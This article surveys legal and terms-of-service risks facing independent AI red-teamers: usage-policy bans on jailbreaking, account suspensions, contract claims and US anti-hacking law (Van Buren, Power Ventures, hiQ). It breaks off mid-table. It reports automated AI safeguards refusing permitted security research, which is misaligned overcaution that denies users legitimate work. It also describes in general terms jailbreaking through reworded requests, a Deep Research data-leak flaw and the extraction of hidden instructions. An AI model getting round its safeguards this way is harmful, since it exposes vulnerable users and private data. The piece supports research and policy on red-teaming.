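# Legal and terms-of-service safe harbor for independent AI red-teaming

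## Why testing an AI model from outside can break its rules

Independent red-teaming is the adversarial testing of a released AI model by people its developer neither employs nor commissions. The testers look for safety flaws, such as a chatbot giving out dangerous instructions or leaking private data. Much of the work is jailbreaking, which means finding an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The companies behind the most widely used models forbid jailbreaking in the terms every user accepts. A researcher who does it anyway can lose their account and, in some circumstances, face a claim under anti-hacking law.

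A safe harbor would remove some of that risk. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise or a law that protects good-faith research from legal action if it follows set rules. A technical safe harbor is a company's promise that researchers will not lose their accounts for such research, or that it will restore accounts it restricted wrongly. An open letter in March 2024 asked AI companies for both. Much of the vocabulary in this debate still comes from the paper behind the letter, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024).

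### Who tests a model, and on whose terms

The term "red team" comes from security, where it means a group with permission to attack an organisation's systems as an enemy would. AI researchers use it more broadly, and Longpre and colleagues explain that it now covers testing for many flaws besides security holes, with or without the company's explicit consent. Most of the legal trouble comes from testing without that consent.

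Developers consent to a lot of the testing done on their models. Their own staff attack the models, and they invite outside experts to test them before release. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls the in-house testers first-party evaluators and the contracted ones second-party evaluators. Policy discussion tends to focus on these two groups and overlook independent third-party evaluators.

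An audit can go deeper than either, because the evaluator may work inside the company with access to its infrastructure, staff and documents. An agreement between the evaluator and the developer usually governs this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests controls such as company-managed devices, logs of the evaluator's activity and terms for withdrawing access. Some writers also use "audit" for testing from outside. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, committed to "embedding" independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges before a model is deployed.

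All this gives the evaluator more to examine, but the company controls the terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) criticizes this arrangement, describing the whole practice as resting on the goodwill of a few companies. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), external evaluators typically get limited model access, limited technical information and little time. An independent tester usually gets even less, with only the same chat window or programming interface (API) as any other customer, but the developer does not choose the tester, the question or the deadline.

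### What outsiders have found

A test before release also goes out of date, because developers keep training their models and adjusting the safeguards after launch. Longpre made this point in an October 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, and estimated that more than a billion people were using general-purpose AI by then. They will try things that no in-house team thought of. In an early finding by outsiders, Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that safeguards that held in English failed in languages with little digital text for a model to learn from. A developer's own team may not speak the languages of its users.

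More recent cases involve leaks of private data. In June 2025 the security firm Radware told OpenAI about a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that does online research. Attackers could have extracted data from Gmail accounts linked to the service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). The victim would not have had to click anything. By early August OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, and Radware told the cybersecurity news site The Record that it had seen no sign of real attacks.

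In October 2026 a team at Parameter Labs found that opening a single shared ChatGPT link could expose a user's private chats. OpenAI confirmed the problem three days after the report, fixed it within eight days and paid the finders $5,000, according to the RBC-Ukraine news story *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання*. The team tested only on its own accounts.

Individual researchers also find flaws. In *URGENT*, a report submitted on the disclosure platform Bugcrowd, Uzonyi (2026) described ChatGPT exposing other people's health and personal data. OpenAI accepted the report, fixed the flaw and paid $2,000. The description of what leaked is Uzonyi's own, and he discusses how hard it is to tell a real breach from text the model made up. He also put the words "Non-malicious discovery" in the title, which suggests he expected somebody to doubt his intentions.

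Midjourney, which runs an image generator, responded very differently to an outsider's finding. The artist Reid Southen, writing with Gary Marcus, showed that its system had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification, as Longpre and colleagues report. (Southen is one of the colleagues, so this is partly his own testimony.)

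Four cases are too few to show that companies pay for security holes and punish embarrassing findings about what their models produce. Three of the cases come from OpenAI, and a company has less reason to keep quiet about a report it paid for than about an account it closed. Still, the difference fits the terms of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays for reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". Terrible advice from a chatbot does not clearly fall into any of those categories.

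### One test, from account to report

A usage policy is a company's list of permitted and forbidden uses of its AI system. The terms of service, the contract between company and user, make the policy binding, so breaking one of its rules breaches the contract. Users agree to the terms by using the service, without signing anything. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) expressly include the policy. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to comply with the company's Usage Policies and allow OpenAI to suspend or delete an account for a breach.

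Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will give self-harm instructions to a distressed teenager. Both companies require accurate registration details, so she can open an account under her own name without breaking any rules. But if she registers as a fifteen-year-old to see what a user that age would see, she breaches the terms before asking a question.

The researcher then asks the chatbot for methods of self-harm. That request is itself an example of forbidden use under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. If the chatbot declines, as it should, she rewords the request to get around the safeguard, because she is testing whether it always declines. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its guardrails "by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" without prior authorization.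 OpenAI bans bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and the clause makes no exception for research.

One successful bypass would not prove much, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The researcher would like to make several hundred attempts, which requires a script. But OpenAI bars individual users from extracting output automatically, and Anthropic bars automated access to its consumer services unless it has given permission or the user connects with an API key. Moving to the API solves this problem, but a June 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* for customers contains the same ban on bypassing safety mitigations.

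By now the company's monitoring may have flagged her. Anthropic reserves the right to limit or end a user's access when it suspects a violation, and it forbids using a different account to get around a ban. If it banned her, continuing under a colleague's login would be another breach.

Reporting is the one step of outside testing that the companies clearly want. Anthropic gives users an email address for reporting harmful outputs, and OpenAI has a bug bounty. But an honest report of a jailbreak also gives the company detailed evidence of a breach of contract that it is entitled to act on. A company's vulnerability disclosure policy also sets out what outsiders may test, how they must report and when they may publish, and some finders object to these conditions. A researcher writing as requilence (2025), who had reported an apparent leak of other users' chats to OpenAI, urged companies to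 stop using bug bounty rules to restrict disclosure. Anthropic also forbids using its consumer services for conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms". Read literally, that might cover a critical paper, although publishing a paper is not obviously a use of the service.

A careful tester can avoid most of these breaches by registering honestly, paying for the API and keeping to one account. She cannot avoid the jailbreak, because it is the experiment, but she can get permission first. One route is a researcher access program, in which a company approves chosen researchers and gives them credits, deeper access or looser safeguards. In 2024, according to a summary of the safe harbor proposal written by its proposers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, only a relatively small group of researchers selected by companies had legal authorization to evaluate the risks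 of deployed models. Other researchers may drop a study, narrow it or leave it unpublished because they fear the consequences, which is known as a chilling effect.

### Accident and misuse look alike in a log

The researcher in this example is studying what happens when a product fails a vulnerable person who is using it normally. She is not studying crime. Writers on AI risk often separate preventing misuse from studying how systems fail or cause unintended harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, with malicious users as the clearest case, and accident risk as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways.

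A company enforcing its safeguards and usage policies mostly sees text. A few hundred requests for self-harm methods, many worded to slip past a filter, could come from a researcher, someone in danger, or someone building a website to hurt people. Under the US Department of Justice's 2022 definition, good-faith security research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend this definition to unwanted model behaviour in general. A company can't tell from a prompt alone whether the sender meets these conditions. It would have to know who sent the prompt, why, and what happened to the answer.

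Researchers who study misuse look even more suspicious in a company's logs. To learn whether a model would help a criminal with a weapon or a fraud, they have to ask it roughly what the criminal would ask. The company's suspicion is reasonable, because a real criminal can claim to be a researcher. The hardest question in the debate over safe harbors is whether any promise could protect researchers without also protecting criminals.

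The two-way split leaves out what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural causes. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a typical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this cause structural because the pressure came from the market and from inside the firm. They were not writing about red-teaming, but a developer racing its rivals also has reasons to leave an awkward flaw alone, and its own testers work under the same pressure.

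### Hosted models and downloadable ones

Outsiders have studied powerful online services for years, often against the owners' wishes, and social media companies have responded by suspending researchers' accounts and sending cease-and-desist letters. Longpre and colleagues give two reasons why developers have even more control over outside research on hosted AI models, which run on the developer's servers. Prominent models require an account, unlike search engines, and a chatbot's answers are private, unlike many social media posts. Someone studying hate speech on a social network can look at what other people have posted, but someone studying a chatbot has to produce the bad answers personally, under an account that the developer can watch and close.

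Downloadable models avoid this problem. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. No company sees the prompts, and there is no account to close. Local testing suits accident research well. *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (Townsend, 2026), for example, reports that researchers at George Washington University have built a mathematical model to predict when locally run AI models will start behaving badly in the middle of a conversation. Local testing is still subject to contracts, since downloadable models come with licences. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a downloadable model from 2023, ends the user's rights if the model's outputs become part of intellectual property litigation. However, Meta could not learn of the breach by watching the user's prompts.

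In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that outside red-teaming was concentrated on Llama 2, which researchers could attack without risking an account, and on OpenAI's models, which were highly capable and had the public's attention. Researchers would rather test the systems that millions of people use, because flaws there do immediate harm. A local copy is a poor substitute because a hosted product adds input filters and an interface to the model, and the developer can change any of it without notice. An outsider often cannot tell which part blocked a request. A flaw in a downloaded model may not exist in the hosted one, and the researcher needs an account to find out.

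## How usage policies and account bans reach researchers

Developers write account rules mainly with wrongdoers in mind. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic drew on patterns of misuse it had seen over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance when it revised the policy in October 2026. The same rules apply to a researcher testing whether Claude would help with an influence operation.

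### What the clauses forbid

Unlike OpenAI's terms, Anthropic's usage policy has an exception for authorized jailbreaking. But Anthropic's consumer terms separately forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", with no such exception, so a cautious researcher would want written permission covering both documents.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars content that helps people get around safety filters, and gives "manipulating the model to contravene our policies" as an example. A Google support page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also lists attempts to circumvent safety protections, so a failed jailbreak can still count as a violation. Google may allow exceptions for educational, documentary and artistic purposes, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines*. Researchers can't be sure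 in advance that they will get one. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of Meta, Midjourney and the chatbot company Inflection also ruled out jailbreaks and similar tests.

Anthropic's new policy adds a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic has said that model testing remains permitted and that it will enforce the ban mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). Without that statement, the ban might seem to cover someone who insults and threatens a chatbot for an hour to test its safeguards. Anthropic has not published a full definition of abusive behavior.

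Reverse engineering means taking a finished product apart to work out how it functions. OpenAI forbids users from trying to discover the "underlying components of our Services, including our models, algorithms, or systems", and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same wording. Its *Business terms* also forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks", in which someone uses a model's answers to copy it. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid reverse engineering in more traditional software language. Most red-teaming falls well outside these clauses because testers study what a model does, not how the company built it. But many chatbots follow hidden instructions from the developer, and a researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal them could be accused of discovering an underlying component.

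The bans on building competitors vary more. OpenAI and Google limit theirs to competing models, while xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, includes competing services. Anthropic's consumer terms cover any competing product or service, and they expressly include using Claude to "develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Anthropic's Usage Policy also forbids training a model on Claude's outputs without prior authorization, whether or not the new model would compete. That could stop a safety project. For example, a researcher who wanted to use several hundred harmful answers from Claude to train a small filter that recognises such answers would need Anthropic's permission, even though the filter would not compete with Claude. A 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers allows a "Permitted Exception" to its ban on building competitors.

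A doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology says Anthropic restricted his use of Claude under its rules in autumn 2026. He was using a strong open model to generate training examples for another AI model, and Claude to submit the jobs and analyse the results. He says Anthropic's safety system treated this as training a competitor, switched him from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked work on two common methods of adapting a model to a task. He complained to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a post on X that drew more than 277,000 views.

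The Russian technology site iXBT reported this under the headline *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения*, which describes a "mass" blocking of paying users. The student was the story's only source, and Anthropic had not commented when iXBT published it. If his account is right, he did not train anything on Claude's outputs, since the examples came from the open model. He may still have broken the consumer terms, if those were the terms he accepted, because their ban on training models applies wherever the data came from.

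These rules can also change in the middle of a study. Anthropic updates its Usage Policy every year. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice when a change to its terms materially harms users, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them.

### From a flagged prompt to a ban

Companies first look for violations with software. Google's automated systems scan use of its Gemini API for hate speech, dangerous content and other violations, and staff may review a project that keeps looking suspicious. For this purpose, Google keeps prompts, the context supplied with them and the model's answers for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. A red-teaming project consists largely of requests for the content these systems look for, so it would look suspicious for as long as it ran.

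Some safeguards immediately stop the model from answering. Anthropic says that triggering such a block does not by itself mean that the user has violated the policy, which matters to testers because they trigger blocks on purpose. If the user's wider pattern of behaviour leads Anthropic to suspect a violation, it may still warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it. According to ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the policy change, warnings and limits are new to the sentence listing these measures. Anthropic already warned users before the change, according to a 2025 version of its help page, *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*.

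The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* says that Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account. In a laboratory that shares one account, one member's jailbreak tests would count against colleagues who use Claude to write code. Anthropic's consumer terms also allow it to end a user's access without notice if it believes that the user has breached them. OpenAI may close an account even without a breach if the account's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else".

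On 23 October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known online as log4j. About two days earlier, the researcher had posted on X about taking control of a 2025 Samsung television, after noticing that its advertisements were strangely well targeted. OpenAI's email cited a violation related to "Cyber Abuse" and included an appeal button, but it did not identify the activity in question, according to the Vietnamese business site CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan" chỉ vì làm việc này* (2026).

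log4j denies having used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and says that the work was only reverse engineering of software on a local machine. In Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, log4j blames a "primitive classifier", meaning a crude program for sorting acceptable requests from suspicious ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because only log4j and the company know what log4j typed. Even the connection to the television is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that log4j used OpenAI's tools to hack it, but log4j's post about the ban did not mention the television, as CafeF points out. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban, according to Kiến Thức, another Vietnamese news site.

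According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied on X to the wider complaints about Codex, the company's coding tool. He said that users should not lose their accounts simply for reverse-engineering devices, and that Codex does not prohibit it. He described the blocks as largely accidental, the result of difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries, and said OpenAI was fixing the problem. He conceded that OpenAI's safeguards had stopped work that its rules allow, but his post does not establish that log4j's ban was a mistake.

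Clearer rules would help only partly, because an automated filter can refuse work that the written policy permits. On 24 October a user asked OpenAI to publish guidance on whether people with ordinary accounts may analyse the software on their own devices and take full control of those devices, or whether they need Daybreak, its program for vetted security defenders. Anthropic's policy comes closer to answering that question by expressly allowing security research "on systems you own or operate". Yet users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, have reported warnings and refusals when they tried to reverse-engineer software.

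log4j was not red-teaming an AI model, and neither was the student in Hong Kong. Both were using one as a tool for other research. Their cases are useful mainly because they show how the enforcement works when a company suspects somebody who claims a legitimate purpose. People who test the models themselves have less room to protest, because they usually have broken the rule.

### Reasons and appeals

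In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney, Inflection and Cohere. Not all of them disclosed how they identified and punished violations, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but not at the other four. Researchers therefore did not know what an appeal would have to prove, or whether a company ever restored an account because the work was in the public interest.

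Among the companies whose current rules are easy to compare, Anthropic has changed the most since then. Its help page, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms and registration from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban. Banned users can appeal through a form, but they must log in with the banned account to reach it. OpenAI still hears appeals, and its email to log4j at least gave a category of violation. Google notifies users in the product or by email after confirming a violation. Kiến Thức advises Gemini users to appeal by following the instructions in that notice, and reports that the companies have not published a common time limit for deciding appeals.

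A label such as "Cyber Abuse" does not identify the prompt that caused the trouble, so the researcher has to guess which part of the work to defend. The appeal process can also seem designed for other problems, such as hacked accounts. OpenAI's help page *Why did I receive a warning about my account* asks for the dates of any suspected compromise and details of unauthorized card charges. A researcher would have to explain a study's purpose and method under "relevant context or details regarding your usage".

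Figures on the results of appeals are scarce. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* reports second-hand that roughly 3.3% of appeals to Anthropic succeeded and that appeals restored only about 0.12% of banned accounts. If no account appealed more than once, fewer than 4% of banned users appealed (0.12 divided by 3.3). These figures do not show that Anthropic turns away deserving researchers, because many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers and fraudsters, who have little reason to appeal and ought to lose if they do. A researcher's chances could be much better than 3.3%, but they can't be determined from the overall rate.

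After log4j's ban, several people said OpenAI had closed their accounts for the same reason, although they had done nothing related to security. One said OpenAI rejected an appeal in under an hour with a form letter. Another reported getting an account back about 20 minutes after appealing several times. CafeF could not verify these stories. If both are true, the outcome of an appeal may depend too much on the user's persistence.

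### What a ban costs

The direct cost of a ban is usually small. log4j reported losing about $500, along with some accumulated resets of usage limits. Anthropic does not refund a subscription when it ends a user's access for a violation. A user who is wrongly banned can recover only a limited amount. OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or whatever the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses the same formula but counts only the previous six months. A researcher who lost a grant because a ban interrupted her experiments could not recover the grant under either cap, although some jurisdictions restrict such clauses.

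Repeated bans cost more, and the clearest case is Reid Southen's suspensions from Midjourney, which Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024. Unlike in the log4j and Hong Kong student cases, Southen was testing the AI system itself. The paper puts the cost of suspensions without refunds at "hundreds of dollars" and says that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account. It includes no explanation from Midjourney, so the case rests largely on Southen's version of events.

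Midjourney could have defended the bans as enforcement of copyright rules. Its terms at the time warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read the updated terms as a threat against research into copyright. The warning does not mention research, but the only way to show that an image generator copies film stills is to make it produce some, and the resulting image looks the same whether the user wanted evidence or just wanted the picture.

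A ban can also disrupt work unrelated to the test. Researchers use the same accounts to write code, analyse data and run other studies, and they cannot repeat an experiment on a model after losing access to it. According to Kiến Thức, repeated violations at Google can in some cases affect the user's whole Google account as well as access to Gemini. Someone who keeps email and research notes with Google therefore risks much more by testing Gemini than by testing a chatbot from a company with no other services.

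Anthropic lets banned users on its individual plans log in to export their data. But its consumer terms allow it to delete that data, so a careful tester would save transcripts as she goes. Continuing on someone else's account after a ban may raise questions under anti-hacking law.

### When a company could sue for breach of contract

A company can close a researcher's account without going to court. To win damages for breach of contract under California law, which governs the consumer terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have to prove that a contract existed, that it kept its side of the contract or had an excuse not to, that the user broke the contract, and that the breach caused a loss. If a jailbreaker accepted the terms, the company can probably prove most of this. The loss is harder to prove, because several hundred prompts that a researcher bought at the normal price cost the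 company little, except perhaps the time its staff spend investigating them.

A company might instead argue that the published findings drove customers away. X Corp., which owns the social network X, made a similar argument in 2023 when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X claimed, among other things, that CCDH had broken the platform's terms by collecting posts automatically, and it sought compensation for the revenue it lost when advertisers reacted to the reports.

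In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer of the federal trial court in San Francisco dismissed the case, concluding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. He rejected the contract claim because the advertising losses came from what CCDH had published, and X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. X could not avoid that requirement by suing over how CCDH had gathered the posts.

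The ruling should encourage red-teamers whose findings are accurate, but a company that could show a direct loss from the testing itself, such as the cost of a service disruption, would be in a stronger position than X was. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Judge Breyer's decision does not bind other judges, but a ruling there would bind the federal court in San Francisco, one of the courts named in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms.

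A company may also seek a court order to stop the research. To make this easier, Anthropic's consumer terms have users agree in advance that breaking the rules on using Claude would cause irreparable harm, and give up the right to oppose an injunction or demand proof of actual damage. Courts generally decide for themselves whether an injunction is justified, so this clause may be weaker than it looks. Still, it is meant to remove the need to prove a legally recognised loss, which is the point on which X lost.

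The terms can also make a dispute expensive. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover its losses from a breach or an alleged breach, including reasonable lawyers' fees. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations to cover such costs, and only for third-party claims, but this could include a university with a business account.

OpenAI sends most disputes with individual users to private arbitration before a single arbitrator if they can't be settled informally within 60 days. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. OpenAI can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse", and it would probably describe a jailbreak that way. A researcher's win in arbitration would not set a precedent for anyone else. Some companies waive part of these rights in safe harbor clauses for security testing.

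### How much research the rules deter

The case for a safe harbor depends partly on whether usage policies and account bans lead researchers to limit their work. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that they do, based on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who evaluate AI systems. They wrote that many researchers waited to see what others had done without punishment and then stayed within those limits. Some shared results only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. Researchers also had an incentive to choose milder problems, for example by testing text when images would have been more offensive.

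Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that this sample left out people who had decided against such research, including any whom legal uncertainty had deterred, so the discussions could understate the chilling effect. They could also overstate it, because the participants were proposing a remedy and gave no count of abandoned or altered studies. Longpre and colleagues also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. This is decent evidence that the fear existed among active researchers, but it gives little indication of how many studies the fear stopped.

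Some of the paper's own evidence shows that the bans had not stopped independent red-teaming. The paper cites a long list of jailbreaks and other attacks that outsiders had published since 2023, many of which the companies' terms prohibited, and it describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The bans may still have influenced who did red-teaming and which flaws they looked for.

Lax enforcement gives researchers little protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that failing to enforce a rule does not waive their right to enforce it later. So a student whose jailbreaks went unpunished for a year could still lose her account the week before a deadline. An established professor with a university lawyer and accounts at several companies can take that risk more easily. If the rules deter anyone, they probably deter people with fewer resources first, and those people are also the least likely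 to have taken part in the 2024 discussions.

The complaints of October 2026 add a little evidence about how researchers respond to restrictions. Matt Brown, principal consultant at the security firm Brown Fine Security, described restrictions similar to those others had reported. He suggested that overcautious safeguards were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and in other AI models, according to IBTimes UK. He continued his research with GLM 5.3, a downloadable model that no company could take away from him, and had already used it to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank.

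Someone testing the safeguards of ChatGPT or Claude cannot do the same, so Brown's experience may understate the effect on red-teamers. Decomp.wtf, a project for making software and games easier to modify, also shut down around this time, but no one has established that AI restrictions contributed.

Company figures on bans could help if they separated research from other suspected violations, since a total would mix researchers with fraudsters. According to CafeF, OpenAI has not published numbers on bans like log4j's. A survey would have to reach people who planned a test and then dropped it, and ask them why. Some will have run out of money or interest, and those who feared losing an account may have had other reasons too.

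## When testing a model could count as hacking

A company that sues for breach of contract can ask for money or a court order. Hacking claims are more serious because the government can bring them too, and a conviction can mean prison. The main federal anti-hacking law in the United States is the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Courts have since narrowed it enough that typing forbidden prompts into one's own account is unlikely to violate it. Testers who come back after a ban, or who get a model to fetch somebody else's data, face more legal risk.

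### The claims a tester could face

The CFAA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, lists seven offences. The one that worries researchers most applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. "Without authorization" covers outsiders with no permission to use the computer, while "exceeds authorized access" covers people who use their permission to obtain information they are not entitled to. Nearly every computer connected to the internet counts, including the servers that run a chatbot. A first offence usually carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for profit, was furthering another crime or a civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000.

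It is a separate offence to knowingly send code or a command and intentionally cause damage without authorization. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. This offence can apply to a paying customer as easily as to an intruder. Two others cover reckless and unintended damage, but only when the person had no authorization to access the computer.

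A company can also sue under the CFAA if a violation causes it damage or loss. In practice it will usually have to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. If staff time alone is enough, fifty hours at $100 an hour would reach $5,000.

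### Van Buren and the broken promise

Until 2021, American courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms could be a federal crime, a split described in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020). Four regional federal appeals courts, covering states including Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas, held that people exceeded their authorized access if they used it for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching an agreement, a policy or terms of service. Three others, covering states including New York and California, required the user to get past a technological barrier. A researcher in Boston therefore ran a criminal risk that a researcher in San Francisco sending the same prompts did not.

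The disagreement reached the Supreme Court in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. In an FBI sting, he looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Van Buren. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that people exceed authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when they enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. A worker who opens a folder she is allowed to open does not break this law, whatever her reason, but she does if the folder is closed to her. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", since a user either can or cannot get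 into a system or a given area of it. She wrote that the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who send personal email from a work computer.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that permission to use property normally depends on the circumstances. A valet who may park your car may not take it for a joyride. On that view, a usage policy limits a chatbot customer's permission in much the same way, so she may ask for recipes but not for poisons. The majority's reading of the CFAA rules out that argument. Usage policies mostly regulate what people do with a model they are allowed to use, and breaking one is a matter for contract law.

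In a footnote, Barrett left open whether a gate has to be technological or whether limits in contracts or policies could also close one. Schneier on Security's *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021), a post on the blog of Bruce Schneier, one of Siva Kumar's co-authors, welcomes the ruling as good for security researchers but calls the footnote confusing, because the rest of the opinion seems to answer that question. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* shows little concern about the footnote. Its author, who uses such research methods and has taught them to students, expects courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly. But a contract that shut someone out of a system entirely might still count as a closed gate.

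### When permission is withdrawn

In 2020, a year before Van Buren, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely violating the terms of a consumer website is not a crime under the CFAA. The case involved Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University who wanted to know whether hiring sites rank candidates differently by race or gender. The sites' terms prohibited false information, but the researchers planned to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies, pay any fees the sites charged, and compare the rankings. They would label the postings as fake so that real users wouldn't waste time on them.

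The ruling fits studies in which a researcher registers with a chatbot as a fifteen-year-old, but it has limits. Bates is a trial judge whose decisions do not bind other courts, and he left open the possibility of civil liability, according to Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020). Also, no site had banned Wilson and Mislove.

Facebook v. Power Ventures, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerned a website that gathered a person's social media contacts in one place. Facebook users had given Power Ventures permission to use their accounts, but Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address. Power Ventures switched to other addresses and carried on. The court held that breaking Facebook's terms would not by itself have been access without authorization,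 but that continuing after the letter was. The users' consent was not enough, because after the letter Power Ventures also needed Facebook's permission.

That reasoning could apply to a banned researcher who borrows a colleague's login. Even if the colleague agrees to share the account, the company has already refused the researcher access.

The same court was more favorable in 2022 to hiQ Labs, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn had sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its access. The judges compared a CFAA violation to "breaking and entering" and concluded that the law protects only information behind some kind of permission requirement, according to *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022) on Eric Goldman's blog. Anyone with a browser could read the profiles, so there was no permission for LinkedIn's letter to revoke. The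 ruling was on a temporary order, and the court found only that hiQ had raised "serious questions", according to Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* (2022). Another court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the case settled, according to Wikipedia's *HiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*.

Power Ventures is the closer precedent for most AI models because users have to log in. A banned tester would have a much better argument under hiQ if the chatbot answered anyone without requiring an account.

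What a company could claim as loss is also uncertain. Facebook met the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its employees spent investigating and responding to Power Ventures. But the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 2021 that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. Judge Breyer relied on that passage when he dismissed X Corp.'s CFAA claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, because X had claimed the cost of an internal investigation rather than harm to its systems. If other judges agree with him, a company whose only expense was reading a researcher's transcripts would struggle to sue under the CFAA.

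### What survives of the 2020 warnings

Siva Kumar and colleagues examined which of eight attacks on a machine-learning service, such as a paid image classifier, would violate the CFAA. They assumed the attacker was a legitimate customer bound by terms modelled on Google's. The table shows their answers, including whether the access claim would succeed under each of the two readings that courts then used.

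| Attack | What the attacker does | Access claim, if breaking terms counts | Access claim, if only barriers count | Intentional damage claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Words or alters an input to get the wanted answer | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | Infers sensitive features of the training data | Possible | No | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Possible | No | No |
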